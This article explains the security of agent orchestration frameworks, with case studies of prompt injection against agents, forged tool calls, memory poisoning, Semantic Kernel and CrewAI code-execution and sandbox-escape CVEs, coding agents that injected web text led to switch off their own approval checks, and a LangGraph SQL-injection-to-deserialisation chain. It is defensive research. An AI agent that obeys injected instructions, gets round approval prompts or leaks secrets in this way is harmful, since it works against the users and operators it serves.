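# Security of agent orchestration frameworks and attackers' reuse of published AI artifacts

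## How an orchestration framework works, and what a published AI artifact is

An agent orchestration framework is software that connects language models to tools, stored state and other agents. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To let it query a database or book a meeting, a developer has to supply a program that describes the available tools to the model, runs the ones named in the model's output, and feeds the results back as text. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI, Semantic Kernel and Langflow run this loop and also handle tasks such as saving progress and passing work between agents.

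Orchestration frameworks have bugs, like all software that handles strangers' data. Unlike most software, they let a model's output decide which function runs next, and strangers may have written some of the model's input. Developers in this field also publish much of their working material, including model weights, prompts and ready-made agent code. Attackers download this material to study it, practice attacks on it, alter and redistribute it, or simply run it.

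### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, an employee asks an office agent to check a supplier's invoice against the company's orders and draft a reply. The agent has tools for reading files, querying the orders database and writing a draft. A second agent, which can send mail and approve payments, then takes over. Because the supplier wrote the invoice, text from an outsider enters the system even if everything works as intended.

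*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a trust boundary as a point where data or requests pass between components with different privileges, so the receiving component has to judge for itself what the data or request is allowed to do. The paper lists seven: user to model, outside content to model, model to tool, and agent to filesystem, execution environment, memory and other agents. In this vocabulary, a component "trusts" data when it acts on the data without making that judgement.

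The framework first assembles the prompt, which is everything the model will read on this turn: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, the conversation so far, any notes from memory, and a description of each tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's API inserts the tool definitions into the system message. Whoever wrote a tool's description has therefore written part of the system message. That is usually the developer, but it may be a stranger if the tool comes from a separate program the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools.

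*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) divides the sources of all this text into authenticated ones (users and system processes with a current login) and unauthenticated ones (files, APIs, web pages, logged-out users). A framework can track this division, but the model receives a single run of text. Markers in the text may show which part came from whom, but nothing forces the model to respect them. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the request, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. In *SoK*, a systematization of agent security research, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) advise operators to assume that the model may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

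The model now replies with either an answer for the employee or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. Here it names the file reader and gives the path of the invoice. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code runs the tool, or Anthropic's servers do for a few tools such as web search. This is only partly reassuring, because the code runs whatever the reply names.

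The framework then parses the call. It picks out the tool's name, reads the arguments (usually in JSON, a text format for structured data) and can compare them with the tool's schema, the list of fields and types that the tool accepts. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's output follow the schema in the first place. These checks cover only the call's form, which an attacker can imitate. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who knows a framework's tool-call format can ask the model to repeat a piece of text word for word, and the framework treats the repeated text as a genuine call and dispatches it. The paper reproduced this on six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. A schema can require an argument to be a string, but the parser cannot determine who chose the string or whether it is a path that this agent should open for this employee.

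At dispatch, the framework looks up the function the model named and calls it with the parsed arguments. OpenAI's sample code, which fetches a horoscope, compares the name, decodes the JSON and passes the value directly to the function. This matters little for a horoscope, but a function that opens files or runs commands does so with the permissions of the process that hosts the agent, which can be wider than those of the person who asked. If an outsider's text can pass through an argument and be executed as code, the outsider has remote code execution, meaning they can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore class the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before execution.

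The file reader returns the text of the invoice, and the framework appends it to the conversation, so the supplier's words are in the prompt for the model's next turn. Anthropic's API puts them in a user-role message, in a block marked as a tool result. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a flaw called "principal trust inversion". Instructions are meant to rank in the order developer, operator, user and environment, from highest to lowest, but most implementations in effect treat text from the environment as if it ranked high. In the abstract, Chu attributes all the surveyed attacks on the tool layer to this flaw, but a figure caption attributes only most of them to it.

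The wording of an injection affects whether it works. Lazer and colleagues asked agents built on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw to summarise a status report, and gave them a tool for reading a secret file that the task did not need. Fake system notices and orders to ignore all earlier instructions failed on all four frameworks. Text that presented the secret file as necessary for a complete summary got the agents to call the tool on every framework except AutoGen. It made no difference whether the text came from the user or the retrieved document. None of the agents repeated the secret in its final answer. All of them ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often current models would fail.

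The loop then repeats, this time with a query to the orders database, and continues until the model replies without a tool call. The framework saves its state as it runs. LangGraph writes a checkpoint, a snapshot from which a run can be resumed, at every step, and LangChain, the company behind it, provides separate stores for facts that should outlast the conversation. Both may now contain the supplier's text. They may also contain anything written by someone who has gained access to the database that holds this state, and the framework will normally load that data as if it had saved it itself.

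Lazer and colleagues also tested the effect of false memories by planting fabricated records in a long-term memory that agents on all four frameworks shared. The planted records were retrieved at a rate of 82.3%, and the agents reproduced the false claim in 45.1% to 49.3% of responses, depending on the framework. These percentages are hard to apply to a system that works, because the agents used their memory poorly even without an attack (their "clean accuracy" in the same experiment was 24% to 33%). Still, the gap between the two rates shows that a model doesn't always repeat a false record it retrieves.

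Finally, the framework hands the job to the second agent, which can approve payments. The second agent receives a message that the first agent wrote after reading the invoice. Frameworks give agents names or session IDs, but these identifiers do not authenticate anyone. In another experiment by Lazer and colleagues, an upstream agent read a project summary containing a request with a target file and a claim of administrative authority, and copied the request into a structured handover. The downstream agent had permission to read files, so it read the protected file and put the secret in its report. This happened on all four frameworks, and the researchers stopped it on all of them by adding a check on whether the first agent had the right to delegate such an action. Part of that check was application code, so installing one of these frameworks does not automatically provide it.

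### Libraries, flow builders and personal agents

Quite different products use the same loop. Their security depends a good deal on which machine runs the loop and who can reach that machine.

The simplest orchestration frameworks are code libraries. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), which proposes cryptographic checks on agents' actions, lists LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex and Haystack as frameworks that coordinate multi-step work across tools and models. A developer imports the library into their own program, and outsiders can reach only what that program exposes. The developer also makes most of the security decisions. LangChain and AutoGen both support security checks, but the developer has to add them. In the comparison by Lazer and colleagues, LangChain leaves tool access and approval to the application and has no mandatory sandbox (an isolated environment for running code),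 while AutoGen lets the developer assign tools and approvals to each agent.

A visual flow builder is a server with a graphical editor. Langflow users drag components onto a canvas, where each component does one step, and connect them into a "flow" that the server can run for other programs through an API. Some components are Python code, and users can install ones that other people wrote. By default, Langflow listens at an address that only the same computer can reach, but its developers document how to deploy it to serve flows over the public internet. An attacker who breaks into such a server gains access to a machine that routinely runs other people's workflows, often with the credentials those workflows need.

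Coding agents and personal agents have access to one person's files and accounts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, executes code and edits files on the user's machine. freeCodeCamp, citing the project's documentation, describes OpenClaw as a self-hosted gateway between AI agents and chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. An agent connected this way may read a stranger's message while it has access to the same tools it uses for its owner.

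### Published AI artifacts and MITRE ATLAS

A published AI artifact is any model file, dataset, configuration, prompt, agent skill or agent code that outsiders can obtain. "Published" is a loose word here, since it covers things that their owner released on purpose and things that somebody left in an open storage folder. The main kinds are these:

- Weights, the trained parameters of a model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.
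- Configuration files, which record a model's architecture and settings, often in YAML (a plain-text format for settings) or Python.
- Chat templates. A chat template is a small program, shipped with a model, that formats a conversation into the text the model reads.
- System prompts, which reveal how a developer has told an agent to behave.
- Datasets for training or testing.
- Agent skills, packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder with one file of metadata and instructions, to which the author may add scripts, reference documents and other resources. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025.
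- Workflow files. IBM, for instance, advertises that Langflow users can export their work as JSON.

Several of these contain more executable code than their names suggest. Chat templates are programs, skills can include scripts, and a Python configuration file is code. Even weights may be a security risk, because loading a model often executes code saved in the model file, as MITRE's *Model* warns.

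That warning is an entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional attack techniques. MITRE draws the entries from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams, so an entry alone does not prove that criminals use the technique. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports monthly releases and a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity. It also reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that extended ATLAS's coverage of agents and language models.

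The most important entry for published artifacts is MITRE's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts* (AML.T0002), in which adversaries "search public sources, including cloud storage, public-facing services, and software or data repositories" for AI artifacts. MITRE's examples are the software used to train and deploy models, training and test data, and model configurations and parameters. They don't include prompts or agent skills, so the definition above is somewhat wider. Attackers particularly want artifacts from the victim organisation itself, because these may match what it runs in production. The artifacts can help them build a proxy model, a stand-in on which to prepare attacks against a system they cannot inspect. Access sometimes requires registration or a written request, and a victim that hosts the files on its own infrastructure may be able to see who downloaded them.

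MITRE's *Models* (AML.T0002.001), a sub-technique, covers attackers who obtain either a model that the victim uses or a representative one, meaning a similar architecture or a pre-trained model. They often then tailor their attack to the victim's model. They may search for configuration files in YAML or Python and for common storage formats such as ONNX, Pickle and PyTorch. In both entries, the attacker obtains a public artifact. The earlier warning about model files belongs to a separate entry, AML.T0010.003, in which the attacker passes a compromised model to the victim.

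### Three positions for an attacker

A flaw's danger depends partly on what an attacker must already be able to do to exploit it. A network attacker can send requests to the server that runs the framework. This attacker needs network access to the server and, if it requires a login, an account or a way around the login. The attack may not involve the model.

A content attacker can only place text where an agent may read it, such as a web page, an email or the supplier's invoice, and cannot connect to the server. The attack works only if the agent fetches the text and the model follows it, so it is less predictable than a request to a vulnerable server. But a firewall that blocks incoming connections does little to stop it, because the agent fetches the text itself as part of its normal work.

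An attacker can publish an artifact (a model, skill, package or workflow file) and wait for a victim to load it. If the artifact contains code that runs when it is loaded, the attacker doesn't need prompt injection.

Other authors classify attackers differently. Chu's "external" adversary has no access to the system and can only inject content, so the scheme poorly fits an anonymous stranger who connects to an exposed server, even though many conventional security advisories concern such strangers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five classes, adding insiders and outside services that an attacker has taken over. Such a service can do what a content attacker does, but from a source the agent has more reason to rely on. Attackers in different positions can also achieve the same result. For example, a content attacker whose text reaches a badly written tool may obtain remote code execution without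 ever connecting to the machine.

Security advisories use common labels to identify and rate such flaws. A CVE number publicly identifies one vulnerability, so vendors and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. The KEV catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, but a flaw missing from the catalog may also have been exploited.

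## Model-written arguments that reach code, files and databases

The arguments in a tool call are text and have no effect until a function uses them. In the invoice example, the model might write the supplier's name as the argument of the orders query. If the tool pastes that name into the text of a query, any query syntax in the name can change what the database does. Web developers call this SQL injection, after the usual language for database queries, and have long avoided it by sending the name separately from the command, as a value to look up. A strange name then matches nothing. File paths and code carry the same risk. A path can point outside the folder the developer intended, and an interpreter will run any valid code in the string it receives.

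Agents make the problem worse. A programmer who writes a function for internal use usually knows which parts of the program will call it. A function offered as a tool may receive arguments shaped by a stranger's text, and it handles them as if a developer had written them. In a blog post on two flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, the company's security researchers compare this with the early web, when applications passed user input directly to databases and file systems.

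Frameworks have had such flaws for years. Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier* traces several remote code execution problems in LangChain that appeared to belong to a single CVE from 2023. The problems were in separate components, including one for arithmetic and one for SQL databases. An early fix to the arithmetic component blocked some of the attack strings in the original bug report, but attackers could still run system commands. More recently, Callahan's news round-up *30 Days of Agent CVEs* (2026) reported similar flaws in the frameworks Langroid and PraisonAI.

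### A city name that Python evaluates

Microsoft's researchers built a small "hotel finder" agent to demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, a flaw in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. The agent keeps its hotel records in the framework's In-Memory Vector Store, a collection that a program can search by similarity of meaning. The agent gives the model one search function, which takes a city. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the function with "Paris" as the city. The framework then filters out records for other cities and ranks the rest by similarity.

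The flaw was in the first step. The framework wrote the filter as a Python lambda expression (a small unnamed function) that compared each record's city with quoted text. It inserted the model's argument between the quotation marks and passed the resulting text to `eval()`, which runs text as a Python expression. This works for "Paris", but an argument that contains a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, and Python then treats what follows as code.

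An attack requires a way to influence the agent's input by prompt injection, and an agent that uses the Search Plugin, backed by the In-Memory Vector Store, with its default configuration. Under these conditions, the researchers needed only one prompt to start the Windows calculator on the machine that ran the agent. An attacker could have started a harmful program in the same way. The researchers don't report how often a model followed the prompt, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack was.

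Microsoft's official advisory (2026) describes the danger more narrowly, as an attacker submitting filter strings over the network to an application that accepts them from users. The developer of a hotel finder whose users only type sentences could have read this and concluded that their product was safe. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10, rated exploitation unlikely and reported no known cases. The advisory is also inconsistent about access, because its score assumes an attacker with an ordinary account while its explanation describes an attack that needs no sign-in.

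### Forbidden names and permitted ones

Semantic Kernel's developers had expected someone to try injecting code into the filter. Their validator first parsed the line into a syntax tree, in which every name, operator and function call is a separate node. It rejected anything other than a lambda expression, then searched the tree for any name on a list of dangerous names. If the expression passed, Python ran it without the built-in functions, such as the one for opening files.

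None of these precautions stopped the attack. An attacker could put malicious code inside a valid lambda expression, and the list of dangerous names lacked several that Microsoft's researchers needed. Removing the built-in functions didn't help because every Python value is linked to its class, and an expression can follow links between classes until it reaches something that can load system functions. The researchers also noticed that the validator examined only two kinds of node, so it would have missed a forbidden attribute written in a different notation, although their own attack didn't use this.

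A blocklist of this sort is complete only if its developers have thought of every route to a dangerous operation, and Python has many. An allowlist permits only what legitimate users need. A hotel search only needs to compare a field with a value, and perhaps combine two such comparisons. If developers forget to list an operation, an allowlist produces an error message, whereas a blocklist may let an attacker in.

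Version 1.39.4 repairs the flaw with four layers of checks:

- Only certain types of node may appear in the filter, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values.
- Where a function call is allowed at all, it may only call functions on an approved list.
- The filter may not use attributes that lead from an object into Python's class hierarchy.
- The only bare name the filter may contain is the lambda's own parameter, which stands for the record under examination.

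Three of these are allowlists, but the ban on certain attributes is still a blocklist. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change described as blocking dangerous attribute names, so anyone who read only that advisory would think the whole repair was a blocklist. The blocklist now matters much less, because an attacker who found an attribute missing from it could use that attribute only in an expression made of permitted parts. However, the filter is still a Python expression. Comparing the stored city directly with the argument would have left no expression to check. Microsoft presumably kept the expressions because some developers want filters that do more than match a city.

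### A download function offered by mistake

An attacker could exploit the second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, without disguising code as data. The framework has a plugin that lets an agent run Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The sandbox's file system is separate from that of the host, the machine that runs the agent. Helper functions on the host move files into and out of the sandbox.

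In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, a developer had accidentally put a `[KernelFunction]` marker on the download helper. This marker makes the framework offer a function to the model as a tool, with a description of its parameters. One parameter set where on the host the helper would save the file, and the helper didn't check it, so the model could choose where to write.

An injected prompt could have the agent create a script inside the sandbox and download it to the Windows startup folder, so that the script would run on the host the next time a user signed in. The cloud sandbox worked as intended throughout, and the arguments were well-formed, so checking the tool call against its schema would not have caught the attack. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could use it to copy login keys or other secrets into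 the sandbox.

The fix in .NET version 1.71.0 removes the marker, so the model can no longer call the download helper. According to Microsoft, that change alone stops the attack. Microsoft also added a check for developers who call the helper from their own code, which resolves a path to its full form and compares it with a list of permitted directories. It describes the similar protection for uploads as opt-in, so a developer who wraps the upload helper in a new tool has to switch it on.

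MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. For users who cannot upgrade yet, the record suggests a filter that checks each call to the two helpers and accepts only listed paths. CISA noted no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 9 February 2026, only three days after the record came out.

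### When the intended sandbox is unavailable

CrewAI had a Code Interpreter Tool that ran Python written by the model. The tool's argument is supposed to be code, so checking it for code is pointless, and safety depends on where the code runs. CrewAI meant it to run in a Docker container, an isolated environment on the developer's machine. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a restricted Python environment called SandboxPython instead.

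CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026, VU#221883) describes how code could escape SandboxPython's restricted environment (CVE-2026-2275). SandboxPython blocked a list of modules, but the list omitted `ctypes`, a standard module that lets Python call functions written in C. The attacker had to be able to influence an agent, directly or through something it read, and the developer had to have enabled code execution or added the tool by hand.

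A second entry, CVE-2026-2287, concerns the fallback itself. CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running. The company partly disagreed, telling the Center that the tool checked for Docker at the start of each execution and that its documentation described the fallback. The documentation page, *CodeInterpreterTool*, does describe the fallback environment, which it calls "very limited", and notes that the tool writes its choice of environment to standard output. A developer who had tested the agent with Docker running could easily miss that line months later, after Docker had crashed or somebody had moved the agent to a different server. The agent would keep working with weaker isolation, which security engineers call failing open. A tool that fails closed is less convenient but safer, because it refuses to run until its sandbox is back.

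The other two flaws resemble the Semantic Kernel ones. A tool for loading JSON files read any path it received (CVE-2026-2285), and search tools fetched any web address (CVE-2026-2286). The search flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to request addresses the outsider cannot reach, such as internal services that hold cloud credentials. The Center warned that an attacker could chain all four flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-2275* (2026) gives the first flaw a score of 9.6 and marks it as absent from the KEV catalog. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the fallback flaw 9.8. These scores give little information about how often Docker is down.

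CrewAI first planned to add `ctypes` and related modules to the blocklist, show clearer warnings, and "evaluate" an option to fail closed. When the Center published its note on 30 March 2026, almost three months after notifying the company, no complete patch existed. By 20 May CrewAI had given up on the blocklist. It removed the tool, including the Docker mode and SandboxPython, and told users to run code with outside sandbox services. It also added common checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, though developers can turn off the path checks in a setting.

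CrewAI considered all four flaws fixed at that point, but its changelog shows that a release after mid-August tightened the address checks again, applying them to every redirect and to the machine the connection reaches. Checking only the address the model wrote is not enough, because an address that looks harmless can redirect to an internal one.

### Eight coding agents

Coding agents, unlike Semantic Kernel and CrewAI, are finished products, and they normally ask the user for approval before an action that looks risky. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents. The researchers withheld the agents' names because the vendors were still handling the reports. They intercepted the messages between agent and model, and reverse-engineered the products where they could.

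Researchers found 15 security issues in eight agents. In five, they combined several weaknesses to run commands of their choice, and in four they could take files from anywhere on the machine. Neither attack required the user to approve anything. In all eight, an outsider's text could reach the model by at least one route, such as a web page, a file or a message on a code-hosting site.

The combinations are more instructive than the totals. One agent stored its approval setting in a file in the programmer's workspace, the folder the agent edits. Text on a web page could tell the agent to turn off approval in that file and then run a command. Another agent let the model decide whether each command required approval, so a successful prompt injection could also control that decision.

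Five of the 15 issues concerned the parsing of commands, more than any other category. A command line can hold several commands, and an agent has to separate them correctly before it can tell which ones are harmless. Some agents overlooked line breaks or other ways of joining commands, so a dangerous command could run alongside a permitted one. One agent had an allowlist but only checked that a permitted command appeared somewhere in the line, not that it was the command that would run. Allowlists are still the better choice, but they only work if the program checks what it is about to execute, and shell syntax is much harder to parse than a hotel filter.

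Lee and colleagues also found that two agents would run tools that the user had disabled. Part of the problem was that nobody had settled who should check a tool's name. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's interfaces compared the name in the model's reply with the list of available tools, but Anthropic's did not at the time. If developers used Anthropic's models and relied on the interface for this check, their agent had none. The forged tool calls that Ananto and colleagues later demonstrated are closely related to this flaw.

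When the paper appeared, two of the reported issues had received CVE numbers and been fixed. Others duplicated earlier reports (two according to the text, three according to the accompanying table). The list of 15 leaves out issues that vendors called intended behaviour. Vendors' security policies generally excluded attacks that begin with an action by the user, such as searching the web or downloading a repository. Lee and colleagues object that programmers do these things routinely, which seems right, since a coding agent has to read outside material to be of much use. The paper omits product names and version numbers, and these products change quickly, so readers can't tell from it which flaws remain.

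### Who has to check what the model writes

Microsoft's researchers conclude that the fault in the Semantic Kernel cases lies in "agent architecture and tool design". They argue that the model did what it was designed to do when it turned language into structured tool calls, and that developers should treat any parameter it can influence as if an attacker had written it. Both fixes support this conclusion, since they closed the attack routes without changing a model. Microsoft (2026) also demonstrated a later exploit chain in AutoGen Studio, in which a web page could start programs on a browsing agent's host. That chain, too, depended on what the software around the model accepted.

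Blaming the "architecture", though, leaves it unclear who is responsible, because several parties build it. In both Semantic Kernel cases, Microsoft wrote the defective part. The developer of a hotel finder supplied only records and a search parameter, and would have had to read the framework's source code to discover that it evaluated the city's name as code. Developers who used the cloud sandbox also didn't ask for the download helper to be made a tool.

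Many maintainers nevertheless leave validation to the application developer. In the documentation for its newer Agent Framework, Microsoft tells developers to treat arguments from the model as untrusted input, much like user input in a web application. LangChain's disclosure programme on the bug-reporting platform Intigriti excludes prompt injection and flaws in a developer's own code. If the framework runs a developer's code or integrations as designed, the programme classes that as expected behaviour. An older LangChain bounty policy also excluded LangChain's tools. However, LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure* excludes prompt injection only "without demonstrated exploitability". A report showing that an injected prompt leads to code execution might therefore be eligible under one LangChain policy but not another.

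LangChain has behaved better than the strictest reading of these rules would suggest. When the security company Cyata reported LangGrinch, a flaw that let model output influence data the framework later rebuilt into objects, LangChain patched it and made its default settings safer. CrewAI moved in the same direction, first advising users who needed strict isolation to make sure Docker was available, then removing the tool. By contrast, the security researcher Ponte (2026) claims in *The Orchestration Trust Gap* that Microsoft closed his report on Semantic Kernel as "Developer Error". Nobody has independently confirmed his account, and most of the tests he presents as bypassing the repair used versions 1.47 and 1.48, below the repaired 1.71.0.

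The maintainers have a good argument when the developer writes the tool. No framework can determine whether a particular employee may see a particular supplier's orders, or whether a function called "archive" deletes the original. If a developer's tool passes a string from the model to a command line, the framework cannot reliably distinguish an attack from the tool's normal use. But the argument is weak for a framework's built-in functions. Semantic Kernel's own code allowed the city name to run as Python, so that was the natural place for a check, and one repair there protects every application that upgrades. CrewAI is a more mixed case because its users had switched on code execution and could have read about the fallback, but only CrewAI could make the tool stop when Docker stopped.

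Coding agents usually have no application developer between the vendor and the user. The vendor writes the tools, the approval rules and the loop, so the next person who could catch a bad argument is the user, who was not asked for approval in the *Takedown* attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers, tool providers and users. That is reasonable, but the unchecked tool names show that checks can be missed if nobody assigns them. It makes sense for both sides to check these names, since comparing a name with a short list takes almost no effort.

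Microsoft has begun to move more of the security work from developers into its framework. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, a feature that enforces rules about which untrusted data may influence which sensitive tools. Microsoft criticises developers' hand-written allowlists there as non-deterministic. The term does not suit a list, but a list of permitted values does lack a record of who supplied the value. FIDES is experimental and, according to Microsoft's documentation, works only in Python. For agents written in .NET, the platform of the accidental download tool, Microsoft advises developers to follow its general guidance and require approval for high-risk tools.

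## Saved agent state that is loaded as code or trusted objects

Agents often have to stop in the middle of a job. In the invoice example, a manager might not approve the payment until the next morning, and if the server restarted overnight, an agent that kept everything in memory would have to start again. LangChain recommends LangGraph's checkpoints for workflows that wait for a person, for continuing conversations, and for recovering from failures.

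LangGraph writes a checkpoint after each round of steps, some of which may run in parallel. The checkpoint contains the agent's working data, such as the conversation and the results of tool calls. It also records which data each step has already received. According to LangChain's reference documentation, LangGraph uses this record to determine which steps to run next. LangGraph stores metadata, such as the step number, with the checkpoint. All checkpoints from one conversation or job share a thread ID, which separates them from other users' checkpoints.

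Someone who can alter a checkpoint may be able to rewrite the conversation or change what the agent does next. In LangGraph, they could also run code on the server.

### How loading data can run code

A running program holds its data as objects, such as a message with a sender and a date. It saves an object by converting it to bytes (serialisation) and loads it by rebuilding the object from those bytes (deserialisation). Loading is fairly safe if the bytes can describe only numbers, text and lists. But a program usually needs a saved date to load as a date object, not as text, so the bytes also have to record what kind of object to build, and the loader calls the function that builds it.

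If a loader accepts the name of any function, whoever writes the saved bytes can choose what code runs when they are loaded. Python's own format, pickle, has this problem, and attackers also use it to hide code in model files. Restricting a loader to a fixed set of object types limits which functions it can call. LangGraph disables its pickle option by default.

LangGraph writes checkpoints in MessagePack (msgpack), a compact binary format similar to JSON. Msgpack natively handles only simple data, but developers can add their own types. LangGraph added one that stores the name of a Python module, the name of an object in that module, and an argument. On loading, LangGraph imported the module, looked up the object and called it with the argument.

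This lets a few lines of code rebuild many kinds of object. But the loader didn't check that the name belonged to a harmless class (CVE-2026-28277), so it would also call functions in Python's standard modules that run text as an operating-system command.

### A search filter that returns a forged checkpoint

To exploit the loader, an attacker has to get their own bytes into it. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security company Check Point, shows how to do this with a search request.

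Some applications let users look through earlier states of a conversation. LangGraph's function for this, `get_state_history()`, accepts a filter of keys and values. For example, the key "source" with the value "input" selects checkpoints whose metadata has that entry. When LangGraph stored its checkpoints in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the application, it sent the value separately from the query but pasted the key directly into the query's text. A key containing a quotation mark could therefore add an attacker's own SQL to the query. This second flaw, an SQL injection, is CVE-2025-67644.

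LangChain's advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV republished as *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), demonstrates the injection with a condition that is always true, so the search returns every checkpoint in the database. Porat used the same flaw to add a row to the search results. SQL can combine rows from several sources in one result, and an injected query can supply the contents of a row. LangGraph treated the extra row as a saved checkpoint and passed its bytes to the loader, which called the function they named, so a search request led to remote code execution.

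The injection lets an attacker supply a forged checkpoint without writing it to the database, so restricting write access to the database would not have stopped the attack chain. LangChain's advisory on the loader, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), instead assumes an attacker who can already write to the checkpoint store, perhaps with leaked credentials.

### Who was exposed

The full chain required three conditions at once:

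- The team hosted LangGraph itself.
- It used the SQLite checkpointer, in version 3.0.0 or earlier.
- Its application exposed `get_state_history()` and let users control the filter, including the keys.

An application that set the keys itself and let users choose only the values was safe from the SQLite flaw. Porat reports that LangGraph has more than 50 million monthly downloads, but does not estimate how many applications met all three conditions. Many chat products have no reason to offer such a search.

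Porat also lists users of the checkpointer for Redis, another database, as at risk from a similar injection (CVE-2026-27022) under the same conditions. The consequences there were milder. According to LangChain's advisory, which Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-27022* reproduces, an attacker could insert an "or" into the search so that it covered all threads instead of one. If an application separated its customers only by thread, one customer could then read the others' conversations. LangChain describes no way to use this injection to execute code.

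Porat mentions only unescaped keys, but LangChain found that its code escaped neither keys nor values. Escaping only the keys would therefore not have protected an application that used Redis. Porat also doesn't mention that the affected package is the JavaScript one.

LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not affected by the injections because it runs on PostgreSQL and customers cannot replace the checkpointer. Users who host LangGraph themselves with PostgreSQL are less clearly safe. Porat found that the PostgreSQL checkpointer also pasted some values directly into its queries. These values were supposed to be whole numbers, and LangChain fixed the code as a precaution. The PostgreSQL checkpointer also uses the same loader by default. LangChain considers its hosted customers safe from the loader flaw because typical hosted setups are designed to keep outsiders from altering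 the checkpoint store.

### Repaired versions and a permissive default

LangChain's advisories give these first repaired versions:

- SQLite injection: `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1.
- Msgpack loader: `langgraph` 1.0.10.
- Redis injection: `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2, for JavaScript.

Published accounts of the loader flaw disagree about the fix. Porat recommends `langgraph` 1.0.10 in his summary but gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, a separate package, in his timeline. The official CVE description ends with "No known patch is public", and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) still contained that sentence in May, more than two months after LangChain released the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives 1.0.9 as the last affected version but also lists 1.0.10 and several later releases as affected. A team that relied on these records could conclude that upgrading would not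 help.

Upgrading to the repaired version, 1.0.10, helps, but by default LangGraph still rebuilds every type of object and only logs a warning about unregistered types. To block those types, an operator must turn on strict mode with the `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` setting. LangGraph then rebuilds only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and file paths, and the types it finds in the developer's workflow definition.

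Strict mode also has gaps. Some checkpointers cannot apply the list of types from the workflow, and LangGraph may then skip the check and log a warning. A developer's custom loading function can also bypass the check. LangChain presumably left strict mode off so that existing checkpoints with unusual types would still load. For anyone who kept the default, it was the fix to the SQLite query that broke Porat's chain.

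These packages had similar flaws before and after Porat's report. OSV's *GHSA-4h97-wpxp-3757* (2025) describes an earlier SQL injection in the SQLite package. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) describes an earlier deserialisation flaw in checkpoint loading, which LangChain fixed in `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0. In June 2026 Porat wrote that the loader's JSON route did not lead to code execution. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), published a month later, describes a flaw in that route that could let an attacker who can alter stored checkpoints execute code. The fix is in `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1, so a team that upgraded only to the versions in Porat's article would not have it.

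### Two flaws with separate scores

LangChain gave the SQLite injection a CVSS score of 7.3 ("high") and the loader flaw 6.8 ("medium"). A CVSS score combines how difficult a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do. LangChain assumed that an attacker using the injection would already have local access to the machine and would mostly read data. It assumed that an attacker using the loader flaw would be on a neighbouring network and have high privileges, because they would need write access to the checkpoint store.

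Neither score reflects the severity of the whole chain. The injection removes the need for high privileges, and the loader lets an attacker use the injection to run code as well as read data. Scored as a single flaw that gives a remote user with an ordinary account full control, the chain would rate 8.8 under CVSS, or 9.8 if the user needed no account.

Part of the gap comes from LangChain's assumption of local access rather than from chaining. That assumption is odd, since LangChain's own example of a vulnerable application is a web endpoint. Changing only that assumption to network access would raise the injection's score to 8.5. The US National Vulnerability Database also assumed local access but gave the injection 7.8, according to a copy of its entry in *CVE-2025-67644*. PYSEC-2026-83 raises the loader flaw's score to 7.2 by assuming an attack over the network, but it keeps the requirement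 for high privileges.

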